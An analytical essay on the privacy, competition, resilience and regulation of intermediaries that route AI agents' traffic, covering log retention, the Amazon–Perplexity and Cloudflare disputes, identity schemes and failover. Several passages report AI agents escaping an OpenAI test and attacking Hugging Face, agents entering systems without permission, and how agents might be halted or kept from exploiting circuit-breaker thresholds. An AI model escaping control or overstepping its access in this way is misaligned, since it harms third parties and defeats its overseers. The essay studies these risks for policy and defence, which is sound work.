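The most unusual part of an intermediary's log is its record of the options people rejected. If someone asks an agent to compare divorce lawyers and then does nothing, there is no payment record, but the log keeps the question and whatever the person said to explain it.

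How much an operator collects depends on the design. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an agent that takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. According to a court brief by digital rights groups and others, the agent may also send relevant browsing history. The agent has to send something to do its job, but a screenshot of a shopping account can contain far more than the product a user wants.

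Reading logs used to be expensive, which gave people some protection. At 20 minutes per log, an investigator would need about 333,000 hours to read a million of them. Language models can search them for a fraction of the cost, so an operator or a government could look for everyone who considered changing jobs or attending a protest, instead of starting with a suspect.

### A newspaper's claim on other people's chats

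People with no interest in surveillance also seek stored logs. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles, argued that some users had used ChatGPT to get round paywalls and that deleted chats might contain the evidence. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of users deleting them. It objected that the order forced it to break its promises to hundreds of millions of people who had no part in the case, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June.

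The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, though OpenAI had to retain those it had already saved. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI said more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the dispute. The court decided that removing these details and limiting who could read the sample gave enough protection, and Stein upheld this order too in January 2026.

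The publishers had a reasonable argument, since a company shouldn't be able to destroy evidence by following its usual deletion schedule. But OpenAI's promise to delete users' chats held only until somebody sued. The order exempted business customers whose contracts said that OpenAI would not store their data at all, so their chats were safer than those OpenAI had stored and promised to delete.

Removing names from agent logs would protect people less than removing them from many chats. A log that contains a home address, an employer and a flight can identify the traveller without a name, and redacting all three might make the log useless as evidence.

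### Amazon and other companies' agents

An operator can also decide whose agents may act. Amazon is the main test case because it wants to keep other companies' shopping agents out of its store.

Browsers normally send each website a short text that identifies the software. Perplexity chose not to add anything to reveal when Comet's agent was active, so Amazon couldn't easily distinguish the agent from the customer. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon set up a technical barrier in August 2025 and alleges that Perplexity got past it with an update within 24 hours. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly disguised the agent. In October, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*), and Amazon sued the next month.

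Amazon compared visits by Perplexity's shopping agent to trespass with code instead of a lockpick. Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying and an attack on user choice, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity also argued that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival that weakened its advertising and upselling. In March 2026, a district judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case.

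On 4 August 2026 the appeals court overturned the order. The federal hacking law punishes anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) reasoned that the user accesses Amazon, with the agent as a tool, because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The browser on the user's own computer requests a page from Amazon, then Comet sends a screenshot to Perplexity, which returns instructions to the user's computer.

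The court was also reluctant to interpret a criminal law broadly, because Amazon's interpretation could have made ordinary customers accomplices to hacking. It found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon's witnesses said the agent might miss the best price, but customers had chosen to use it. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon's.

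Smith stressed that the ruling was narrow. It does not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, and a footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. The reasoning may not protect agents that run in a developer's data centre, because those contact the shop's servers directly. The same agent could then be lawful on a laptop but unlawful in the cloud, which seems a poor way to decide who may use one.

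Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court let the ruling stand (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. In an amended complaint of 21 September, it accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The ruling covers only the facts then before the court, so new evidence about the servers could matter a good deal.

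Amazon had also started to block Muse, Meta's personal agent, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to the store were told that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' passwords and ignores the personal recommendations on Amazon's pages. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a wider dispute over who controls the relationship with the customer.

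Some of Amazon's reasons are good, because a shop that can't recognise an agent can't give it separate limits or trace its mistakes. But Amazon is also a competitor. In May 2026 it put its own AI assistant into its search bar by default, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). It also blocks agents that do identify themselves. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) describes a rule against "ChatGPT-User", the name ChatGPT declares when it fetches live pages. Amazon told Bloomberg that agents should respect a business's decision not to take part.

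An agent that identifies itself is easier to refuse and has no guarantee of access. Developers will have little reason to label their agents if the label mainly helps competitors exclude them, and unlabelled agents are harder for everyone to oversee.

### Who decides which bots are good?

Amazon can block agents only from its own store, but a web edge network could affect them on millions of sites because it checks visitors for all its customers. Cloudflare, for example, keeps a list of verified bots, and site owners can admit those while blocking or challenging other automated visitors.

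In August 2025 Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Cloudflare had set up new websites with instructions barring all bots, then asked Perplexity's service about them and received details of their contents. Cloudflare said that when it blocked Perplexity's declared bot, another bot visited, disguised as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that fetching a page to answer a user's question is different from collecting pages in bulk. It also said that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's.

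Cloudflare argues that site owners have the right to choose which bots to allow. Owners can't investigate thousands of bots themselves, and a bot that disguises itself takes that choice away. Critics answer that a single company shouldn't decide which agents count as legitimate on so much of the web, especially one that sells services to both sites and AI developers.

Agents can sign their requests using Web Bot Auth, which works much like the signatures in Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. Any edge network or site can check these signatures, so the system doesn't require a central gatekeeper. But somebody still has to decide which senders to trust, and most small sites will probably accept their provider's default.

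Those defaults could have a large effect. Cloudflare accounted for 40% of the matched addresses in the survey of a million popular sites described earlier. If an agent needs five unrelated sites for a task, the chance that none of them is behind Cloudflare is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and for ten sites it is about 0.6%. An agent that most Cloudflare customers blocked would fail at much of its work, even though each site owner could in theory let it in.

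### Why investigators need records

Anonymity is still not a good default for agents. Chan and colleagues point out that someone can use anonymous agents to create many false identities, for example to distort an online vote. Agents can also make fraudulent phone calls, and a victim who can't connect the call to a person has nobody to sue. Chan and colleagues compare identity checks on agents to the checks on ride-hailing drivers, which make passengers willing to get into a stranger's car. A record of who controls an agent can also help show that it signed a contract on that person's behalf.

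Existing logins provide some of this. A bank knows its customers, so it can usually attribute an agent's payment to one of them. Many other services have only a username, and agents that deal directly with one another have no comparable system. If an investigation needs records from several firms, as in the flight example, it may not be able to link records that are short-lived or anonymous.

The practical problem is giving investigators the records for a particular case without letting operators and governments search everyone's. Each proposed remedy limits a different part of the problem.

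### Keeping the name in escrow

The trusted intermediary that Chan and colleagues suggest for disputes would hold the user's real name while the agent carried a pseudonym. But a single trusted party is another place to apply pressure, as SWIFT was. It could encrypt the list of names and divide the key among several holders. Suppose that the key is the number 7. The trusted party draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each holder one point on it:

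- A court gets (1, 10).
- A privacy regulator gets (2, 13).
- The identity broker gets (3, 16).

Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. One point alone does not reveal the key, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use the same principle with very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that prevents guessing. The trusted party must then delete its copies of the key and the unencrypted list.

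Dividing the key prevents one dishonest employee from looking up names. It gives much less protection if one government can compel two of the holders, so they should be in different jurisdictions. A government may still be able to pressure organizations abroad, as the US did when it threatened SWIFT in Belgium. Escrow also doesn't protect the log, whose contents may identify the user, or stop an operator from banning a pseudonym without learning whose it is.

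### Proving one fact at a time

Selective disclosure lets an agent prove one fact in a document without revealing the rest. Suppose a company gives its agent a digital credential with the employee's name, date of birth, department and spending limit. The company pairs each fact with a long random number, computes a fingerprint of each pair, and signs the list of fingerprints. To prove the spending limit, the agent shows a seller the signed list, the limit and its random number. The seller recomputes that fingerprint and checks that it is on the list, without seeing the other three facts.

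Without the random numbers, a seller could compute the fingerprint of every possible date of birth and find the match in less than a second, because a century has only about 36,500 dates.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that a credential could prove that a real person is responsible for an agent without naming the person. That would make it harder to create thousands of false identities, if the issuer limits how many credentials each person gets.

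Two sellers who receive the same signed list can compare it and learn that they share a customer. An issuer can prevent this by supplying many copies with different random numbers, so that the agent uses a new one each time. More advanced cryptography can prove a fact without showing the list. Neither method stops a powerful seller from refusing to deal with an agent that withholds any fact, and an airline needs the passenger's name in any case. Even when selective disclosure hides facts from the seller, the router that carries the agent's prompts may still read the whole conversation.

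### Deleting logs sooner

Keeping logs for less time reduces the amount of data that anyone can demand, misuse or steal. An operator that carries 10 million tasks a day and keeps full logs for 30 days holds logs of 300 million tasks at any time. If it kept them for a year, it would hold logs of 3.65 billion tasks.

Deleting logs early hampers investigations when people discover harm late. The attacker who entered LiteLLM's agent platform in October 2026 used a key that had leaked 136 days earlier, so a 90-day log would not have covered the day of the leak. One compromise is to delete the prompts and documents within days but keep a record of the pseudonym, the tool, the time and the gateway's decision for longer. That record would often be enough to identify the agent responsible. It might not explain why the agent acted, which can be the main question when a web page has misled it.

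A court can suspend any such schedule, as the OpenAI order shows. Operators could reduce that risk by encrypting the full text with a key that only the customer holds. They could still hand over the file but couldn't read it, so investigators would have to ask the customer to decrypt it. SWIFT made a similar argument in 1992, when it said authorities should go to the banks. This approach works badly when the customer is the suspect.

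### Appeals and neutrality

Privacy measures do little for somebody who has lost access. An operator could be required to give its reason for excluding someone, name the rule and the firm behind the decision, and have a person who didn't make the decision review it. In the Steam dispute, these requirements would at least have established whether a store, a processor, a bank or Mastercard was responsible.

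Reviewing appeals should be affordable for a large service. Suppose a service with 10 million users wrongly suspends 0.1% of them in a year. If all 10,000 appeal and each review takes 20 minutes, the work takes about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time employees. Fraudsters would appeal too, which would add to the work, and the operator couldn't always give them a detailed reason without revealing how to avoid detection. In those cases, it could let an independent reviewer see the evidence instead.

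Making appeals fast enough is the harder problem. In April 2013, more than two years after the blockade began, Iceland's Supreme Court ruled that Visa's local partner had broken its contract with the company that collected donations for WikiLeaks. A business whose agents can't buy or sell may not survive that long. An appeal is therefore much more useful if the service continues until the decision, perhaps with lower spending limits, though an immediate danger could justify suspending it.

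Neutrality duties would limit an operator's grounds for refusal. They can't require it to carry everything, because it has to stop fraud and attacks. A workable duty would require the operator to publish its conditions and apply them equally, including to its own agents. An edge network could still turn away bots that ignore a site's instructions, but it couldn't favour the bots of companies that buy its other products. The duty suits shops less well, since they usually choose their own suppliers and sales channels. Amazon's store, however, is also a marketplace on which many other sellers depend.

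Europe once imposed a similar neutrality rule on SWIFT. After SWIFT refused to admit the French postal service's bank, the European Commission intervened, and in 1997 SWIFT had to open its network more widely. That was fair to the excluded bank, but Farrell and Newman note that even more institutions then joined and came to depend on SWIFT. The rule also didn't protect Iran's banks when the EU itself ordered SWIFT to exclude them 15 years later. A neutrality rule can restrain a hub's operator while making the hub more valuable to a government that wants to use it.

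## Would several intermediaries be safer than one?

A neutrality rule leaves everyone dependent on the same hub. Several competing intermediaries could reduce that dependence and keep one outage from stopping every agent. This works only if agents can use one in place of another, because an agent that has to pass through all of them has more ways to fail.

### Four in a row, three side by side

Suppose the travel agent needs an orchestration platform, a router, an identity broker and a tool gateway to book a flight, and a different firm runs each one. Each service is up 99.9% of the time, which leaves about nine hours of downtime a year. If the services fail independently, all four are up 99.6% of the time (0.999⁴), so the agent faces about 35 hours of disruption a year.

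Suppose three firms offer the same gateway service, each is down 0.1% of the time, and three million agents divide evenly among them. With a single provider, all three million would stop for about nine hours a year. With three, a million would stop at a time, for a total of about 26 hours a year. In both cases, an average of 3,000 agents are down at any moment, so an agent that can't switch providers is no better off with three.

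The benefit of using three firms is that all three million agents stop together only when all three firms are down at once. If their failures are independent, the chance of this is 0.001³, or one in a billion, which amounts to about 0.03 seconds a year. Avoiding a total outage matters because larger outages are harder to cope with. Airlines' call centres could perhaps cope if a third of the travellers' agents stopped, but probably not if all of them did.

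Agents that can switch between gateways gain much more. An agent that can use any of the three loses service only when all three are down, so its nine hours of downtime a year also shrink to 0.03 seconds. No real service comes close to this, because failures are rarely independent.

### When failures share a cause

Engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes with the beta-factor model. It splits each component's failure rate into independent failures and common-cause failures, which stop the whole group. Beta (β) is the fraction of failures that have a common cause. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the model is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics.

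Suppose each of three gateways is down a fraction q of the time, a fraction β of each gateway's failures are shared by all three, and shared failures last as long as other failures. The chance that all three are down at once is then about βq + ((1 − β)q)³. With q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, that is 0.0001 + 0.0000000007, or about one in 10,000. This is only ten times better than a single gateway, whereas three gateways with fully independent failures would be a million times better.

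| Failures with a common cause (β) | Time per year when all three are down | Improvement over one provider |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03 seconds | 1,000,000 times |
| 1% | 5 minutes | 100 times |
| 10% | 53 minutes | 10 times |
| 30% | 2.6 hours | 3 times |
| 100% | 8.8 hours | None |

Adding a fourth provider would hardly change any row except the first, because the improvement can't exceed 1/β. Beyond two or three providers, money is better spent on removing shared causes.

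These inputs are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured β for agent gateways. It is hard to measure even in older industries. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails but very little about common causes. For control systems in nuclear plants, *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes a method that scores a design in eight categories. The worst scores give a β of 0.3 and the best give 0.001, so design can change β by a factor of 300. The model is also a simplification, since a shared fault might stop two gateways and leave the third running.

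Competing gateways could easily share several causes of failure:

- They may rent computers from the same cloud provider, so an outage like the one at AWS in October 2025 would stop them all.
- They may use the same DNS provider or sit behind the same edge network, such as Cloudflare.
- They may run the same software, as many organisations do with LiteLLM. Errico and colleagues advise companies to run redundant copies of a gateway, which protects against a broken machine but not against a bug that every copy contains.
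- They may use the same AI model to scan tool calls.

Three rival gateways that share a model could all lose it at once for reasons unrelated to engineering. As Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026), the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 didn't return worldwide until 1 July. Any gateways that relied on Fable 5 for scanning would have lost their scanners the day it was withdrawn.

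Using different suppliers reduces these risks, though *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), a study of nuclear control systems, warns that diversity never removes them completely. Customers also have difficulty judging how different two gateways are. Reid and colleagues note that a company usually can't find out which models other organisations' agents run on unless a shared agreement requires disclosure. The same is probably true of a gateway's scanner.

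### Thirty attempts, ten per gateway

Dividing traffic also makes some attacks harder to notice. Suppose a gateway raises an alarm when one customer makes 15 suspicious attempts in a day, and a thief makes 30. A single gateway raises the alarm at the 15th attempt. If the thief sends ten attempts through each of three gateways, none does.

The gateways could lower the threshold to five, but this would produce many more false alarms. Suppose 10,000 honest customers each make an average of six attempts a day that look suspicious by chance, occurring at random. A single gateway with a threshold of 15 would wrongly flag about 14 customers a day. If the same customers split their traffic evenly among three gateways, each with a threshold of five, about 1,500 would be wrongly flagged a day.

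If the gateways add their counts together, they can keep the threshold at 15 and catch the thief with no more false alarms than a single gateway. To do this, they have to share the counts quickly and recognise that three accounts belong to the same customer.

### Sharing signals without sharing everything

Gateways can add up their counts without showing one another their logs. Errico and colleagues suggest that organisations could use secure multi-party computation, a family of methods for calculating a joint result from private data. In a simple version, each gateway splits its count of ten into three random numbers that add up to ten. It keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

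| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway A | 4 | −7 | 13 | 10 |
| Gateway B | 21 | 2 | −13 | 10 |
| Gateway C | −5 | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| **Sum that each gateway publishes** | **20** | **4** | **6** | **30** |

The published sums add up to 30, which sets off the alarm, but no gateway learns how many attempts another one counted. (Two of them could work out the third's count by pooling what they know.)

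The loss of privacy comes from the common identifier that the gateways use to add up each customer's attempts. Anyone who obtained all three logs could use the identifier to join them, and would then know as much about a customer as the operator of a single hub. The gateways could limit this by exchanging identifiers only for customers who reach five suspicious attempts at any one gateway. In the example above, that would still expose about 1,500 honest customers a day.

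Organisations can keep their logs separate until something goes wrong. Reid and colleagues describe a system in which each organisation keeps and signs its own records, and a shared identity system lets investigators join the parts that concern one case. Signing prevents an organisation from quietly changing its records later, though it doesn't prove that the recorded actions happened.

Incident exchanges share lessons more widely. An alliance of more than 120 organisations, led by NVIDIA, has drafted a proposal for one covering AI agents, called SAFE, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI智能体失控引担忧 英伟达等120家组织提议建立事故追踪机制* (2026), which relays a report by Axios. Members would report cases in which an AI system got into someone else's systems without permission, leaked confidential information or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected the activity was unauthorised. They would warn affected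 organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four working days and describe their progress on repairs within 90 days.

Four days is fast enough to help other operators fix the same weakness but too slow to stop an attack in progress, so an exchange can't replace shared alarms. Members would also have to keep evidence such as prompts, tool calls and credentials, which conflicts with deleting logs early to protect users. The draft offers no legal protection to companies that report their own failures. NVIDIA's Julien Soriano says there has been almost no resistance so far, but companies may be more reluctant when the incident is embarrassing.

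### Nobody can halt everything

A single hub can stop all the agents that depend on it, but stopping agents that use several platforms takes cooperation. Perez identifies six places to halt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different firms usually control these, and halting an agent at one place may leave the rest running. For example, an agent may find another tool if a gateway cuts one off, and tool calls it has already sent may still go through after the model provider cuts off the model. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none that provides for a halt in several places at once.

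Reid and colleagues likewise conclude that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through shared registries, identity providers and marketplaces. Most of the parts of a coordinated response already exist separately. Stock exchanges have trading halts, software registries can withdraw a bad release, and emergency response teams coordinate on ordinary cyberattacks. But no standards body has brought the operators of agent platforms together to combine these measures. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have for interrupting service. A gateway that suspended thousands of customers because of a rival's mistaken warning might face claims from all of them.

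Voluntary cooperation has worked up to a point. The Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, and containing it took a loose coalition of antivirus companies, domain registries and internet providers. Perez quotes a participant who said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything", because members would have quit. If even one gateway operator refused to halt agents, that could defeat the halt, since developers could move to that operator's gateway.

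A local halt is much easier and doesn't require knowing whose agents are involved. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, about 1,200 agents escaped onto the open internet, and 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing its source. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. Until then, Hugging Face didn't know which operator to ask for a shutdown, and other potential targets couldn't know which agents to refuse. A common identity standard might have shortened that delay, although agents that escape from a test may not carry identification.

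Some people regard cutting the electricity as a last resort. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that US authorities couldn't do this both quickly and lawfully. The authorities would first have to find the right data centre, and in two recent cases on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power.

A joint halt also doesn't have to stop everything. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers that escalate from rate limits on particular agents to a pause on all non-essential agent activity. A sudden rise in transactions between agents might be one trigger. Reid and colleagues would keep the thresholds secret so that agents can't exploit them, which would also reduce the magnet effect seen in stock markets. Keeping them secret will be difficult if dozens of competing operators have to know them to act together.

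An attacker who could forge a joint stop command could cause a wider outage than any single provider's failure. Perez therefore argues that recipients must be able to verify who sent the command and whether the sender has authority to order that particular halt. Perez also proposes a law letting a public agency order gateways and computing providers to interrupt specified agents in an emergency. Each order would expire quickly, and affected parties could have it reviewed promptly. The law would resolve much of the uncertainty about legal cover, but it would also give governments another way to exclude people.

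### Identity without a central broker

A central identity broker can be a single point of failure even when agents can choose between gateways. If sellers ask the broker to confirm each agent's credentials, an outage there stops purchases at all of them, and the broker learns which sellers each agent visits. Decentralised identity removes the broker from individual transactions.

*AgentDID* (2026) describes one such system. The company that controls an agent creates one pair of keys for managing the agent's identity and another for the agent's everyday use. It registers a decentralised identifier, a permanent name that anyone can look up to find the public keys. An issuer checks facts about the agent, such as which language model it uses, and signs a credential confirming them. When the agent buys a plane ticket, it sends the airline the credential and signs the message with its own key.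 The airline can check both signatures without contacting the issuer.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) argues that central management of agent identity can't be expected to work at scale. Decentralisation also makes exclusion harder, because sellers choose which issuers to trust and no single broker can cut an agent off from all of them. The technical standards for decentralised credentials already exist. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that a version for agents that use MCP, called MCP-I, went to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2026, but points out that these credentials can't show whether an attacker has manipulated the agent's reasoning. Agents also lack a widely trusted issuer like Let's Encrypt. If most sellers end up accepting only two or three issuers, those issuers will be the new hubs.

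The weak point of using several intermediaries is revocation. Reid and colleagues explain that without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check a credential, there is no reliable way to announce that it is no longer valid. The news may have to pass through several registries and stored copies. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for a network without a central provider, therefore requires each check to report where the credential's status came from and when someone last observed it. If a registry publishes changes every ten minutes and an airline stores each status for 30 minutes, the airline may accept a revoked credential for up to 40 minutes. An agent that spends £20 a minute could spend £800 in that time.

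The company might have to pay that £800. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but under common law the principal can remain bound to a seller who deals with the agent in good faith and doesn't know about the revocation.

Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage, but agents then need constant renewals, which makes the issuer a central broker again. Reid and colleagues add that frequent renewal works poorly for long-running agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends combining a stable identity record with narrow, short-lived permissions. If each company's own gateway issued the permissions, an outage there would stop only that company's agents, and sellers could still use the permanent identity record to trace an agent later.

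Revoking authority is also more complicated when an agent works for several principals. Suppose a payment agent has authority from both a travel planner and an expenses department. If the planner withdraws its authority, the agent should stop paying for trips but continue to reimburse employees. *VERA* (2026) therefore proposes revoking individual delegations instead of whole agents. An agent that loses its last source of authority would have to stop, even if that authority came from another company.

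### Four designs

There are several alternatives to a single hub. Interchangeable hubs compete for the same customers, who can switch between them. Federated hubs each serve their own members but recognise one another's agents under agreed rules. Organisations can also run local gateways that follow common standards, with no outside hub.

| Design | Who sees the traffic | Who can halt agents | What fails together |
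|---|---|---|---|
| One hub | The operator sees all of it | The operator, for everyone | Every agent |
| Several interchangeable hubs | Each operator sees what its customers send through it | Each operator, though a halted agent may move to another hub | One hub's customers until they switch, or everyone if the hubs share a cause |
| Federated hubs | Each operator sees its members' traffic and any signals the others share | Each operator for its members; other hubs can refuse those agents | One hub's members and any joint tasks, or everyone if a shared identity service fails |
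| Local gateways under common standards | Each organisation sees its own agents | Each organisation for its own agents; sellers can refuse them | One organisation's agents, or all those whose gateways run the same faulty software |

A sealed router such as AEGIS would change the second column, because its operator couldn't read the prompts, but would leave the last column much the same.

Interchangeable hubs are probably the best protection against outages and unfair exclusion, because customers can switch to another hub. However, they also let an agent banned by one operator move to another. Federation handles this problem better. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) notes that members of a federation can block one organisation's registry without waiting for the others to agree. They also don't have to pool their data. In *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025), each registry keeps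 its own access rules, and organisations mainly share fingerprints of their records.

Federation is harder to run than a single intermediary. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) lists out-of-date information, conflicts between members' rules and slow revocation among federation's drawbacks, and concludes that neither central control nor federation is better in every case. For a company whose agents rarely deal with outsiders, a local gateway avoids most of these problems. Federation seems worth the trouble mainly for tasks that cross organisations, such as payments and bookings, where a fraud at one hub is likely to reach another.

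### Making the backup work

Several hubs help only if the second still works when the first fails. Visa's backup switch didn't take over during its 2018 outage. Suppose an agent's main gateway is down 0.1% of the time, a tenth of its failures also stop the backup, and the changeover to the backup fails one time in ten. The agent then has no service for 0.0001 + 0.0009 × 0.1 = 0.00019 of the time, or about 100 minutes a year. A perfect changeover would reduce that to 53 minutes. Operators can find faults in the changeover by regularly moving live traffic to the backup, or by always sending a small part of it there.

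Updates are easier to control than most shared causes of failure. Operators can try a change on a small share of agents first, and operators of separate hubs can also install the same software on different days. The malicious LiteLLM versions of March and October 2026 were all withdrawn within three hours, so a hub that waited a day before installing each new release would have avoided them. Waiting leaves known flaws open for longer, so urgent security fixes need a shorter delay.

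Agents also need credentials that work at the second hub. A separate credential for each hub is safer than a shared one, because the company can cancel one without disabling the others. The company can register these in advance, perhaps with a lower spending limit at the backups. Giving every hub the same keys is simpler, but it creates more places to steal them. If each hub has a 1% chance of a break-in each year, a key stored at three hubs has about a 3% chance of exposure.

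If no hub is available, a local gateway has to decide which calls to let through. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* proposes that the gateway use stored rules for low-risk decisions and refer high-impact or unclear ones to a higher authority. During an outage, the travel agent could keep searching for flights, while the £640 payment waited until the hub recovered or a person approved it. Stored permissions should also expire sooner when the stakes are higher. An hour-old permission may be enough for a £15 refund to a regular customer, but not for a first payment to a stranger.

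## What do regulators require of critical intermediaries?

A company can arrange a backup for its own agents, but it can't inspect a supplier's data centre or make a cloud firm test its recovery plan. Financial regulators can do some of this for suppliers that many banks depend on. The binding rules weren't written for agent gateways, so whether a rule applies usually depends on the operator's size, its customers and what else it does.

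### Two hours to recover

In 2012, central banks and securities regulators agreed on the Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures through two international bodies, CPMI and IOSCO. The 24 principles cover major payment systems, clearing houses and securities depositories. National authorities apply them through their own laws and supervision.

Under one principle, an operator's plans should aim to restart critical computer systems within two hours of a disruption. The plans should also let the operator complete the day's settlements that day, even in extreme circumstances. Visa's European outage in 2018 lasted about ten hours.

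Guidance from 2016 adds that an operator shouldn't restart after a cyberattack if that would make things worse. If attackers have stolen an agent gateway's credentials, restarting it within two hours with the same credentials could likewise do more harm than keeping it offline for a day.

Another principle requires fair and open access, with public criteria based on risk. An annex sets expectations for critical suppliers to these systems, including reliability, security and communication with users. The annex would cover an agent gateway only if a payment system or similar body depended on it.

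### Europe's list of 19

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to manage their technology risks and puts their most important suppliers under direct oversight.

Financial firms must keep a register of their technology contracts. The EU's banking, insurance and securities supervisors collected these registers, decided which suppliers were critical and gave those suppliers a chance to object, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) from ESMA, the securities supervisor. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists the law's four criteria for judging a supplier critical: the effect of a large failure, the importance of the firms that rely on the supplier, whether it supports critical functions, and how hard it is to replace.

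According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), an overseer can request information, carry out inspections and issue recommendations. A supplier that obstructs an investigation or withholds information can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a firm with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum is €1 million a day.

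The overseer's recommendations are weaker, because the supplier can refuse them. It has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain its refusal, and the overseer can publish the refusal. As a last resort, national regulators can make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service. But supervisors choose which suppliers to oversee partly by how hard they are to replace, so this threat becomes less credible as firms depend more on the supplier.

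ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) has 19 names. They include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the data-centre operator Equinix, the telecoms company Orange and the market-data firm Bloomberg. OpenAI, Anthropic and the edge networks Cloudflare and Akamai aren't on the list. The supervisors published it on 18 November 2025, the day of Cloudflare's outage.

Microsoft and Amazon also sell agent platforms, so overseers could presumably examine those once banks rely on them for important work. Dedicated AI developers may also come under oversight. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reports that regulators raised this possibility at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026. They thought AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, but Business Quarter says they set no timetable.

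*Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that some risk managers doubt how far the oversight reaches. Several of the listed companies are European subsidiaries of American firms. The list includes Amazon's European cloud subsidiary, for example, but the AWS outage in October 2025 began in Virginia. Overseers can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the other country's authorities don't object.

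Supplier oversight also addresses only part of the problem. DORA's first annual report attributed just a third of technology failures to third parties (reported in Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

### Nine suppliers in the UK

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, generally on the advice of regulators. The test is whether disruption to a supplier's services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, according to FCA's *Critical third parties*. (The FCA is the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees these suppliers jointly with the Bank of England and its banking supervisor.)

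The UK's regime for critical third parties took effect in January 2025 but bound no companies until 13 July 2026, when the Treasury designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Treasury had found that more than 65% of UK organisations relied on these four for their infrastructure (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

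Form3 is probably the most similar of the nine to an agent gateway, because banks connect to payment networks through its systems. It runs its services on several clouds at once.

None of the nine is a dedicated AI developer. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called for the major AI and cloud providers to be on the list by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. By early December the Treasury had acted only on the cloud providers.

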